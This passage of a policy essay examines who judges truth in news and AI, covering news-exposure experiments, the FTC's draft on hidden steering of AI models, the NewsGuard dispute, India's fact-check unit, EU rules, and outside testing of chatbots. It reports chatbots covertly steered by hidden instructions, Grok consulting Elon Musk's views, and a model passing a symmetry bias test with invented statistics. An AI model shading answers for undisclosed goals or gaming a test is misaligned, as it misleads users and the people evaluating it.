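| Broockman and Kalla | Nearly six hours of CNN a week | Large changes in factual beliefs, and more moderate attitudes | Little: most viewers went back to Fox, and the effects largely faded |
| Guess and colleagues | One extra page a day on HuffPost, or nearly four on Fox | A short-lived gain in knowledge, and little sign of changed opinions | New reading habits for at least eight weeks, and lower trust in mainstream media for up to a year |
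| Levy | Visits to news sites shifted towards the slant of the offered outlets | Less hostility to the other party among people offered its outlets, but no change in political opinions | The drop in hostility was still there about two months later |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed | None detected on eight measures | Unknown, as the surveys ended with the experiment |
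| Altay and colleagues | Two news accounts added | Slightly more knowledge, better judgement of true and false stories, and more trust in news | 51% said they were unlikely to unfollow the accounts |

The size of the change in people's news intake explains part of this pattern. Six hours of CNN a week is a lot, but Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) reports that the Fox home-page group spent only about two extra minutes a day reading, and the HuffPost group nearly 50 extra seconds. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the average user saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If 6.7% of the 51 missing posts were news, users saw three or four fewer like-minded news posts a day, in a season when Americans could hardly avoid the election.

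The effect of choosing sources also depends on the kind of belief. Altay and colleagues found that a very small change had effects, but mainly on knowledge of recent events, where the gain was about one extra correct answer for every eight people. Participants got better at telling true stories from false ones because they believed more of the true ones. Their belief in false stories did not change significantly, and their feelings about parties and countries did not change either. Adding a good source may therefore have a different effect from adding a "false" label, which mostly gives people reasons to disbelieve things.

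Broockman and Kalla attribute their result to what they call "partisan coverage filtering". Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes this as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. During the experiment, CNN concentrated on Covid-19 and election integrity, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. CNN's new viewers learned things that Fox had seldom mentioned. Fact-checkers cannot easily correct this slant, because a channel can broadcast only true claims and still leave its viewers unaware of much of the news.

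*Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested 958 Americans for a commonly feared effect, that such news makes people hold their existing views more strongly, and found few signs of it. Levy's participants became less hostile, and *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 paper, describes moderation even among committed Fox viewers. The larger obstacle is that people don't keep watching; Broockman says consumers of partisan media "don't want to watch alternatives".

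The two results on trust are opposite, probably because the sources differed. Partisan sites lowered trust in the mainstream press, and mainstream accounts raised trust in news. Arbiters often cite the mainstream press in their verdicts, so someone who has spent a year distrusting it will give those verdicts less weight.

### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

An experiment on X points to an explanation for the null result on Facebook that still allows a platform's selection of sources to have political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. One feed showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The other used X's algorithm to reorder those posts and add some from other accounts. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76%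 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and political news. For example, 40.9% of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

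Switching off X's algorithm had no comparable effect, which Gauthier and colleagues trace to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional media, and users who saw the promoted content began to follow conservative activists. Users who later switched to the chronological feed kept following such accounts, so their feed still contained sources the algorithm had led them to choose.

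If that is right, an experiment that turns a system off can find no effect even though the system had one when people first used it. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own design could not capture the effects of earlier years on Facebook. However, the evidence for the mechanism on X is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users.

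The same persistence could help a well-designed credibility layer. In Braghieri and colleagues' experiment, one prompt changed what people followed, and the change lasted at least a month. But the effects of a bad recommendation would also last after the platform had corrected its system.

### AI assistants and preferred sources

AI gives people new ways to choose their news, and many newsrooms hope that personalisation will win back people who avoid the news, according to the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025). In *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built an app to find out what people would choose. It uses AI to rewrite Associated Press articles on request, for example to make them simpler or more cheerful, while keeping the core facts the same. Some users could also pick a liberal or conservative version,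 and others could pick one called "Facts Only".

Most people did not use the app to get partisan news. Where political versions were available, users spent 37% of their time on the regular version. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. Where "Facts Only" was available instead, users spent 46% of their time on it and only 18% on the regular version. Some of that may be due to the name, since few people would say they want something other than facts. The participants had also said they were interested in an AI news app, and the researchers paid them to use it for ten days.

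These choices look very different from those in He and colleagues' experiment, where most people picked the chatbot that shared their politics. But He and colleagues offered no neutral chatbot, so some of the apparent preference for partisan sources may come from the limited options. The partisan split between users of Grok and Perplexity may have a similar cause, since each company offers its own assistant and nobody presents users with a balanced list.

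Users of the app were more satisfied with their news when they could customise it, but Chopra and colleagues found no effect on political polarisation or factual knowledge. This is unsurprising because every version reports the same events. An AI assistant could therefore match a reader's preferred tone without changing the underlying source, although the reader would then depend on the AI to separate fact from opinion correctly.

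AI can also recommend sources to people who did not ask for them. In *Incentivizing news consumption*, researchers used Twitter bots to reply to people posting about non-political subjects and encourage them to follow reliable, balanced news accounts. Altay and colleagues describe the resulting increase in follows and likes for these accounts as slight.

Google's Preferred Sources setting, introduced in August 2025, lets people pick outlets to see more often when those outlets have relevant news. Google says that people click through to a site twice as often, on average, after picking it. But people pick sites they already like, so this figure doesn't show how much of the increase the setting caused. The setting asks people to choose outlets, which is when ratings made a difference on Facebook, but it shows no reliability scores, and people start from outlets they already know. A useful experiment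 would show reliability scores and a few unfamiliar outlets to a random half of the people who open the setting, then track what both groups read and believe for several months.

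## When governments set the standard

Companies set almost every standard described so far. NewsGuard wrote its nine criteria, X chose its scoring formula and xAI wrote Grok's instructions. A reader who dislikes one company's standard can switch to a rival, but a government can impose the same standard on all of them.

The main American proposal comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and took comments until 31 July. No final version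 had appeared by early December.

### The theory of hidden steering

To prove deception, the FTC has to find a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. The draft applies this test to AI in four steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output the technology allows.
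2. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue their own objectives, which normally include accuracy.
3. A company defeats this expectation if it steers the system towards some other objective without telling them.
4. This is likely to deceive consumers, whatever the company's motive.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the Federal Trade Commission's main example, a company that trains a model "surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers, to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. The firm warns that businesses that adapt someone else's model could also face investigation.

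Under this theory, the FTC does not treat honest errors as deception, such as a chatbot inventing a court case because the technology is imperfect, unless the company has misstated how often they happen. The agency also accepts that AI systems balance goals such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of theirs. The notice has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. The FTC gives little guidance on what would be enough, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

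The FTC has a reasonable case for acting against some hidden steering. Users cannot inspect a model's training and may not be able to see its system prompt. They also rely on chatbots for medical, legal and financial questions. For that reason, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). The FTC has already acted against false claims about AI products, including a company's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

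The FTC draft's evidence about what consumers expect is much weaker. The draft cites a finding that people accept AI answers without checking them further more than 90% of the time. The number comes from a magazine article about research by Anthropic, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts in their conversations with its chatbot, Claude. That figure presumably leaves out people who checked somewhere else. Sayyed (2026), a former director of policy planning at the FTC, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the finding may show that people rely on AI, but doesn't show what they believe about its training. He adds that the agency's main evidence of secret distortion is a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

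### Two true answers about pay

An invented example shows what the FTC would have to decide. A government department employs 100 men and 100 women in two grades:

| Staff | Senior grade | Junior grade | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 at $100,000 | 20 at $50,000 | $90,000 |
| 100 women | 40 at $98,000 | 60 at $49,000 | $68,600 |

A user asks a chatbot how much less the department pays women. The chatbot could truthfully answer "about 24% less", which compares average pay, or "2% less", which compares women and men in the same grade. The 24% figure reflects how few women hold senior posts.

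Suppose two developers secretly instruct their chatbots to give only one of the two figures. One chooses 24% because it wants users to notice who gets promoted. The other chooses 2% because it thinks the larger figure makes people imagine unequal pay for equal work. Both have steered the answer for reasons they haven't disclosed. The FTC can't say which of them suppressed accuracy until it decides which figure the user wanted.

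A survey might not settle what users mean by the question. If 60% took it to be about averages and 40% about people in the same grade, either answer would miss what many users meant. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so both developers could be in breach. A chatbot could give both figures, but someone might object that it left out working hours or years of service.

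A chatbot that wrongly said "40% less" because it misread the table would not raise the FTC's concern, while one that correctly said "24% less" under a hidden instruction might. This is consistent with a law against deception, which concerns what companies lead people to believe, but it means the policy would not necessarily make AI answers more accurate.

Sayyed suggests confining the theory to what an investigator can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or avoided data the company said it would avoid. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation would be a good test. An investigator could establish that the instruction existed without deciding whether either man had done so. Whether xAI had promised anything different would still be open to dispute. It markets Grok as "truth-seeking", which a court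 might well treat as a boast rather than a promise.

### What the critics reject and what they accept

The FTC declined a similar role in 2004, when petitioners asked it to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman, Timothy Muris, replied that the agency couldn't do so without evaluating the news itself. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) argues that the same applies to AI, because the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. TechFreedom is a think tank that generally opposes regulation of technology. Its lawyers point out that the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised to be free of political and religious bias, and that nobody thinks the FTC could have enforced that promise.

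They also argue that the market will correct biased chatbots, because consumers can ask several the same question and compare the answers. This is less convincing, because a comparison reveals that two chatbots disagree, but not that a developer told one of them to leave out certain sources. Bias in the pay example would be even harder to detect, since each answer would pass a fact-check. Sayyed similarly points out that alternatives don't protect consumers from a practice that is undisclosed and difficult to detect.

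Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, object that there is no unaltered model for a company to return to. A language model is bad at answering questions after its initial training on text. Developers make it useful by teaching it which answers people prefer, and those preferences involve values. The groups ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editing or print a prominent notice that they put ideology before accuracy, which few people would call consumer protection.

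The comparison with newspapers is strong but incomplete. Any reader can see a newspaper's front page, but a chatbot answers each user separately, so nobody outside the company sees the overall pattern. This is a reason to require developers to disclose more, and the three groups accept some such requirements. They support action against false claims about products, and they think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might be constitutional, because the text already exists and the company would not have to confess to an ideology.

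Free-market groups accept another part of the FTC's case. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, agree that state laws are becoming an expensive patchwork, with more than 1,800 AI bills pending nationwide, most of them in the states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accepts that state laws raise free-speech problems but urges the FTC to show restraint. Purnell and Thierer think enforcement would require officials to compare each company's stated ideology with its model's outputs. They find it ironic that an administration that accuses Europe of censorship would propose this.

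The constitutional objection rests mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The court said it was not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the court struck down the law used to prosecute a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, and the main opinion rejected a general government power to punish falsehoods. Fraud remains punishable, so the FTC will say it is only policing misleading sales claims. *Moody* didn't decide how free-speech law applies to training AI, a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised. The critics have the better argument, but a court could still uphold a narrow case about a specific false promise.

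The draft's choice of targets would be harder to defend. Its examples concern "equity", historical injustices and left-wing ideology, while a footnote exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed notes that a hidden safety rule that frustrates a user also steers that user away from an objective. Consumers may well expect safety rules more than political ones, but the FTC would need evidence of that. The digital rights groups add that a future commission could use the same power against chatbots if it disliked their answers on vaccines or the climate.

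### Colorado's law

The draft would also affect state governments. Under pre-emption, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In announcing the draft, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideology. The original law required companies to avoid outputs that could disadvantage some groups, even through a customer's foreseeable use of them. Colorado revised it in May 2026, but the FTC thinks the new version raises similar concerns because companies may still be liable when customers discriminate. The agency argues that if a developer quietly adjusts its model to avoid that liability, the state has pushed it into deceiving users.

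Disclosure seems to defeat this argument. A company could satisfy both governments by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling users that it has done so. Arnold & Porter suggests that such a law can still obstruct the purpose of the federal one by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose in full. Only a court can settle the matter. The FTC cannot cancel Colorado's statute by issuing a policy statement, because a policy statement doesn't have the force of law.

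Colorado's law is also an odd example of suppressed truth, because it mainly concerns decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, defends a developer's editorial choices about a chatbot's output as speech, but accepts that governments can regulate AI in hiring and housing, where discrimination is conduct. It also argues that fairness and accuracy don't always conflict. A recommendation system at LinkedIn favoured men because they pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would bring its recommendations closer to what employers wanted to know.

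### The FTC and NewsGuard

A government can also put pressure on an arbiter without ruling on any of its verdicts. Advertisers use NewsGuard's scores to decide where to advertise, so a low score can cost an outlet money. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) argues that the US Federal Trade Commission targeted NewsGuard because Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, disliked the score it received.

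In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The agency asked for all documents about NewsGuard's ratings, the names of all its customers, and reporters' notes. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to the investigation, reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages in seven months while the agency kept asking for more.

The FTC approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, in September 2025 on conditions that effectively prohibited Omnicom from using NewsGuard, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard says the agency tightened the wording after Newsmax complained that an earlier draft would have let Omnicom keep using NewsGuard's ratings.

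NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that the FTC had violated its rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson on using the agency's "coercive power" to make online publishers "Do what we say". In *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, Foretek (2026) reports the FTC's reply that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks. NewsGuard had earlier asked the FTC to drop the demand. In response, the FTC assumed that some of NewsGuard's work was protected speech, but denied that the demand would deter an ordinary speaker or that it was issued because of NewsGuard's speech.

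The collusion theory has some merit. If rival advertising agencies agreed to use one list to cut off advertising money to certain outlets, that could be an illegal boycott. NewsGuard answers that it has less than 0.1% of its market, which doesn't rule out a boycott because large companies could still coordinate by using a small company's list. But someone investigating a boycott would need the agencies' communications with each other much more than a reporter's notes. The merger condition also goes further than stopping collusion, since it covers a single company that buys ratings on its own without conspiring with anyone.

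By late April the FTC had withdrawn its demand, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. The trial court denied NewsGuard an injunction. On appeal, the company argued that the agency was suppressing its journalism because of a belief that NewsGuard rates conservative sites unfairly, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). In October, judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

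Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, did better against a similar FTC demand. A trial judge blocked the demand as retaliation for protected speech, and in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that decision during the FTC's appeal. This doesn't settle NewsGuard's case, much of which concerns a condition the FTC placed on a merger between other companies. Such a condition could do more damage than a subpoena because it limits who may buy NewsGuard's scores, even though NewsGuard remains free to publish any score it likes.

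### What the government buys for itself

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable ideas. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documents describing their models.

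A purchasing rule proposed in June 2026, which Szóka and colleagues quote, would make the principles a contract clause. A model would have to be truthful, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It would also have to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", and the contractor could not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers.

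The part about uncertainty is a sensible standard for any arbiter. The part about neutrality has the same problem as the pay example, because the government would have to decide whether choosing one figure was ideological. The order's list of objectionable ideas suggests how the current administration would decide.

Still, a government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys for itself. A supplier can refuse the contract, or perhaps sell the government a separate version. But if separate versions are expensive, the government's terms could shape the chatbot everyone else uses.

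The purchasing clause could also support the FTC's theory. A company that promises neutrality to win a contract has made a claim about its product that the agency might later call deceptive. Szóka and colleagues argue that such a promise should not count, because a promise the government required is poor evidence of what consumers care about.

### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023 India's government amended the country's internet rules to let an official fact-check unit identify online content about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that kept flagged content up risked losing their legal immunity for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

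The threat could work even if it was small. Suppose a post earns a platform $1, and ignoring the unit's label brings a 1% risk of a lawsuit that costs $10,000 to defend. Keeping the post then costs $100 on average, so a platform that cares only about money will remove the post even if it is certain the post is true.

In January 2024, Justice Gautam Patel voted to strike the rule down, while Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold it as a limited measure against misinformation. In March the government formally appointed its unit, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie in September. He found that the rule violated the rights to equality and free speech, and that the words "fake, false or misleading" were too vague. He also found that the state had no duty to ensure that citizens received only information its own unit considered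 true.

The government's press office can still publish its own fact-checks, as it did before the rule, and readers can weigh them as they would any interested party's statement. The court objected to the rule because it gave the government's judgments about itself legal consequences for everyone else.

### Europe's rules for procedures

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how platforms work. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their services pose to elections and public debate, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits. They must also give researchers access to data, and tell users why they removed a post and how to appeal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act doesn't make false statements illegal. Other laws determine whether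 a post is illegal.

The EU's disinformation code began as a voluntary agreement in 2018. Since July 2025 it has served as a benchmark under the Digital Services Act for judging how well a platform manages its risks. Companies still choose whether to sign and which commitments to accept. X left in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. The code commits signatories to working with independent fact-checkers, so the EU supports arbiters of truth without dictating their conclusions.

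Enforcement has partly followed this design. In early 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and any recent changes to it, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). That December it fined X €120 million on three grounds that did not require it to judge whether any post was true: a misleading blue "verified" badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstruction of researchers' access to data.

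The duty to reduce risks is less neutral. To say that a platform has done too little about disinformation before an election, officials need some idea of what the disinformation was. If they rely on independent fact-checkers, they are still choosing the arbiters. A platform that fears a large fine may also remove more than the law requires, as an Indian platform might have done. This part of the act gives officials indirect influence over what people see, though American critics overstate their case when they call the whole act a censorship law.

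### Ruling on truth and ruling on disclosure

These rules differ most in what an official has to find out. Suppose a chatbot gives only the 24% figure for the government department, and a user posts the answer online:

| Rule | What an official would have to establish |
|---|---|
| India's fact-check unit | That the figure is false or misleading, although the official works for the government it describes |
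| The FTC's draft | That the developer steered the answer, that users expected something else, and that the difference matters to them |
| The US purchasing clause | That choosing this figure was a partisan or ideological judgement |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | That a very large platform failed to manage a risk across its whole service, which one answer could not prove |
| A duty to publish system prompts | That the published instructions differ from the ones in use |

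Only the last question has an answer that people with opposite views on pay should both accept, so rules on disclosure are usually safer than rules on truth. But in several cases the distinction does not hold.

Developers make thousands of decisions about a model, too many for any user to read. If the law requires a company to disclose only the decisions that matter, someone has to judge which ones distort an answer, and that requires a view of what the undistorted answer would have been. The FTC's draft looks like a disclosure rule, but it depends on this judgement about accuracy.

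The wording of a required statement also matters. American law lets the government require factual, uncontroversial statements about products. "This chatbot's instructions tell it to report average pay" would probably qualify, but "This chatbot puts ideology before accuracy" would not, because it makes the company accept its critics' description. Even a requirement to provide plain information can go too far. California required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that this probably forced them to express opinions on divisive subjects.

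Governments also often rule on truth without much controversy. In a case against the publisher Agora Financial, the FTC objected to advertisements for a diabetes guide. The advertisements said the guide's method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of the method dealt only with diet. A judge could settle this by reading the guide, and Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC can fairly challenge such claims. The court declined to assess the guide's medical theories and left them for doctors to debate.

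So whether both sides would accept the same evidence matters more than whether a rule mentions truth. A duty to publish system prompts does well on this test, although a prompt is only part of what shapes an answer. Officials would need access to the company's systems, but they could compare the published prompt with the one in use without holding any opinion about pay.

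## Ways to hold an arbiter to account without a government standard

An arbiter can be held to account by its own profession, its published rules, outside testers, readers who can switch to a rival, or people who appeal its verdicts. None of these requires a government official to define truth. They differ in who writes the standard, who can inspect it, who can overturn a verdict, and how easily an interested party could gain control of the standard or the people who apply it.

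### The code that fact-checkers wrote for themselves

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that trains journalists. Its Code of Principles, launched in 2016, commits members to being non-partisan, being open about their sources, funding and methods, and correcting errors honestly. In March 2026 the network had 163 active members and another 22 renewing their membership, according to Demagog (2026), itself a member.

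The members have the final say on the code. Poynter reported that when the network last overhauled it, a senior adviser spent six months consulting members, assessors and outside experts, and the members then voted on the changes. The new version took effect in 2020 and almost tripled the number of criteria, to 31. One excludes state-controlled media, and another requires independent organisations to name every funder that supplies 5% or more of their revenue.

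An outside assessor, usually a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant, first compares an applicant's work with the criteria and makes a recommendation. The network's advisory board then votes. *IFCN’s Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020) describes a board with 11 seats for member organisations, on which six votes were enough to approve an applicant. IFCN's *The advisory board and our pool of assessors* describes a board with 16 such seats, but the threshold is still six. If all 16 voted, an applicant could be approved with ten votes against it. The board's independent members don't vote on applications, so only fact-checkers decide which applicants to approve.

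Peers know the work best, but they may share its blind spots, and they have some interest in protecting the profession's reputation. In 2020, for example, StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group hired by Facebook, was accused of bias and far-right ties (The New York Times, *Fighting False News in Ukraine, Facebook Fact Checkers Tread a Blurry Line*, 2020). The International Fact-Checking Network did not open a formal investigation. It asked StopFake to apply for renewal early, approved the application and published it online, so critics could read the case for StopFake's neutrality but could not vote on the renewal.

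The network can expel a member, but it can't reverse a verdict. From April to December 2020 it received 167 complaints about 11 members and judged 14 of them legitimate. A large number came from one source attacking one member, and most complaints were about individual fact-checks in Facebook's programme. Orsek and Ozsoy state that such disputes are outside the network's responsibility, so someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has to persuade the fact-checker who wrote it.

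Expulsion is a serious threat mainly because of Meta. Outside the United States, the company pays only fact-checkers certified by the IFCN or its European counterpart, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025), so a member that loses its certificate also loses its contract. These contracts are also the most obvious way for Meta to gain undue influence over fact-checkers. IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, found that Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. Among those that answered a question about their dependence on the programme, 37.7% got more than half their revenue from it. The IFCN itself has taken money from Google and Meta, according to its *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*.

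These figures don't show that Meta ever bought a verdict, but Meta could limit the programme in other ways. Its rules exempted politicians' own posts and ads, although fact-checkers could rate political claims that other people made. Meta could also end the programme, and when it did so in the United States, it accused fact-checkers of political bias. They replied in an open letter, published by Factchequeado (2025), that Meta had required them to pass the IFCN's test of non-partisanship. Their answer was fair but made no difference, because Meta could drop them all without proving that any had breached the IFCN's code.

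The same thing may now happen in Latin America. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The volunteers who write the notes have not signed a code. They also seem to cover different claims from the professionals. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta responds that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both can be true if volunteers write many notes on subjects that professionals would not have chosen.

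### What a company's published rules let outsiders check

AI companies have no equivalent of the IFCN, but some publish their own rules. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. In 2025 it added a section, "Seek the truth together", that bars the model from pursuing an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. OpenAI has surveyed about 1,000 people on the document and changed some passages as a result, though it decided which ones to change.

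When an arbiter publishes its rules, outsiders can dispute them. The first Model Spec included a conversation with a user who insisted that the Earth was flat, and in the recommended reply the model stopped trying to persuade the user. Some readers will find that respectful and others will find it negligent, but they can argue about the same text. Outsiders can also check whether the model follows the rules. If a chatbot kept answering the question about the government department's pay with the 24% figure alone, a critic could ask it a hundred times, publish the replies and point to the rule on selective emphasis.

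The critic still could not find out why it happened. The cause might be an instruction, something in the training data or the wording of the question. Businesses that build products on a model can also add their own instructions, and many of the rules are defaults they can change. Grok's case shows the same limit. xAI had published the chatbot's prompt, but it blamed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 on code upstream of the chatbot. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain a model from the Model Spec, but outsiders can use X's open code for Community Notes to rerun the calculation and see whether they get the same result.

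Anthropic has published a test as well as rules. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it described 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in which the two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and the other for an essay against it. A grading model then judges whether the two answers show equal depth, engagement and quality of evidence. The score is the share of pairs that pass:

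| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which is a conflict of interest, although two competitors scored highest. Because Anthropic released the prompts and the grading instructions, anyone can repeat the test with another grader. Anthropic tried GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the answers, while pairs of human graders agreed on only 85%. This may be a sign of consistency, as Anthropic concluded, but AI judges also tend to share mistakes, so the humans might have disagreed over something that both models missed. The gaps of one or two points at the top of the table probably mean little.

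More importantly, the test measures symmetry rather than truth. A model could pass by inventing one statistic for the minimum-wage essay and another for the opposing essay. If a pair of prompts asked for the evidence that a vaccine causes autism and the evidence that it doesn't, an accurate model ought to fail. The test also detects only the problems it was designed to measure. Grok 4 scored 96% a few months after users had caught it searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering.

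A user who gets a bad answer can press a feedback button, but only the company can change the rules or the model. An owner with strong political views could rewrite both in a day. Publishing the rules makes such a change easier to notice, provided the owner also publishes the new version and follows it.

### Testers who do not work for the company

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, is an early and careful proposal for judging AI from outside. It separates honesty from truthfulness. An honest system says what it believes, which is hard to verify, while a truthful one avoids saying false things. The paper recommends holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness that allows for excusable mistakes. Systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise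 as such.

They suggest two kinds of institution. One would test systems before release and certify those that meet the standard. The other would rule on particular statements after release. If someone complained about Grok's answer on the Glasgow fire, the second would establish where the fire was, then judge whether a good system should have avoided naming Tel Aviv given the evidence available on 8 March. If only the next day's reports could have corrected the answer, it would be false but not negligent. This distinction is sensible, and judging answers against a good system means the standard rises as AI improves.

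Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda. The danger grows with the body's authority. A biased fact-checker misleads its own readers, but a biased certifier could push every chatbot towards the same falsehood, or towards silence on the same subject, so readers who compared several chatbots would find them in agreement. Several competing testers would be harder to capture than one official certifier. Even honest testers would need more than random samples, which can miss the few contested verdicts that matter most.

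So far, accountability comes more from competing testers than from certification. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The models have improved since then, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The choice of judges still matters, because broadcasters are good at spotting a misreported story but also compete with chatbots for the same audience.

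NewsGuard regularly tests ten leading chatbots with false claims from the news. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Roughly half of that increase came from answering more often, because the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the answers they gave, the share with the false claim rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. NewsGuard scores a refusal as better than a mistake, and more readers would agree with that during a war than on an ordinary day. The test used only ten false claims at a time. NewsGuard sells data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

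No company has to act on such results, so they influence companies through publicity. For example, ChatGPT cited The Ballot Brief much less after the Washington Post asked about it. Publicity can work quickly, but only if a newspaper chooses to cover the case and the company cares.

### Letting readers choose the layer

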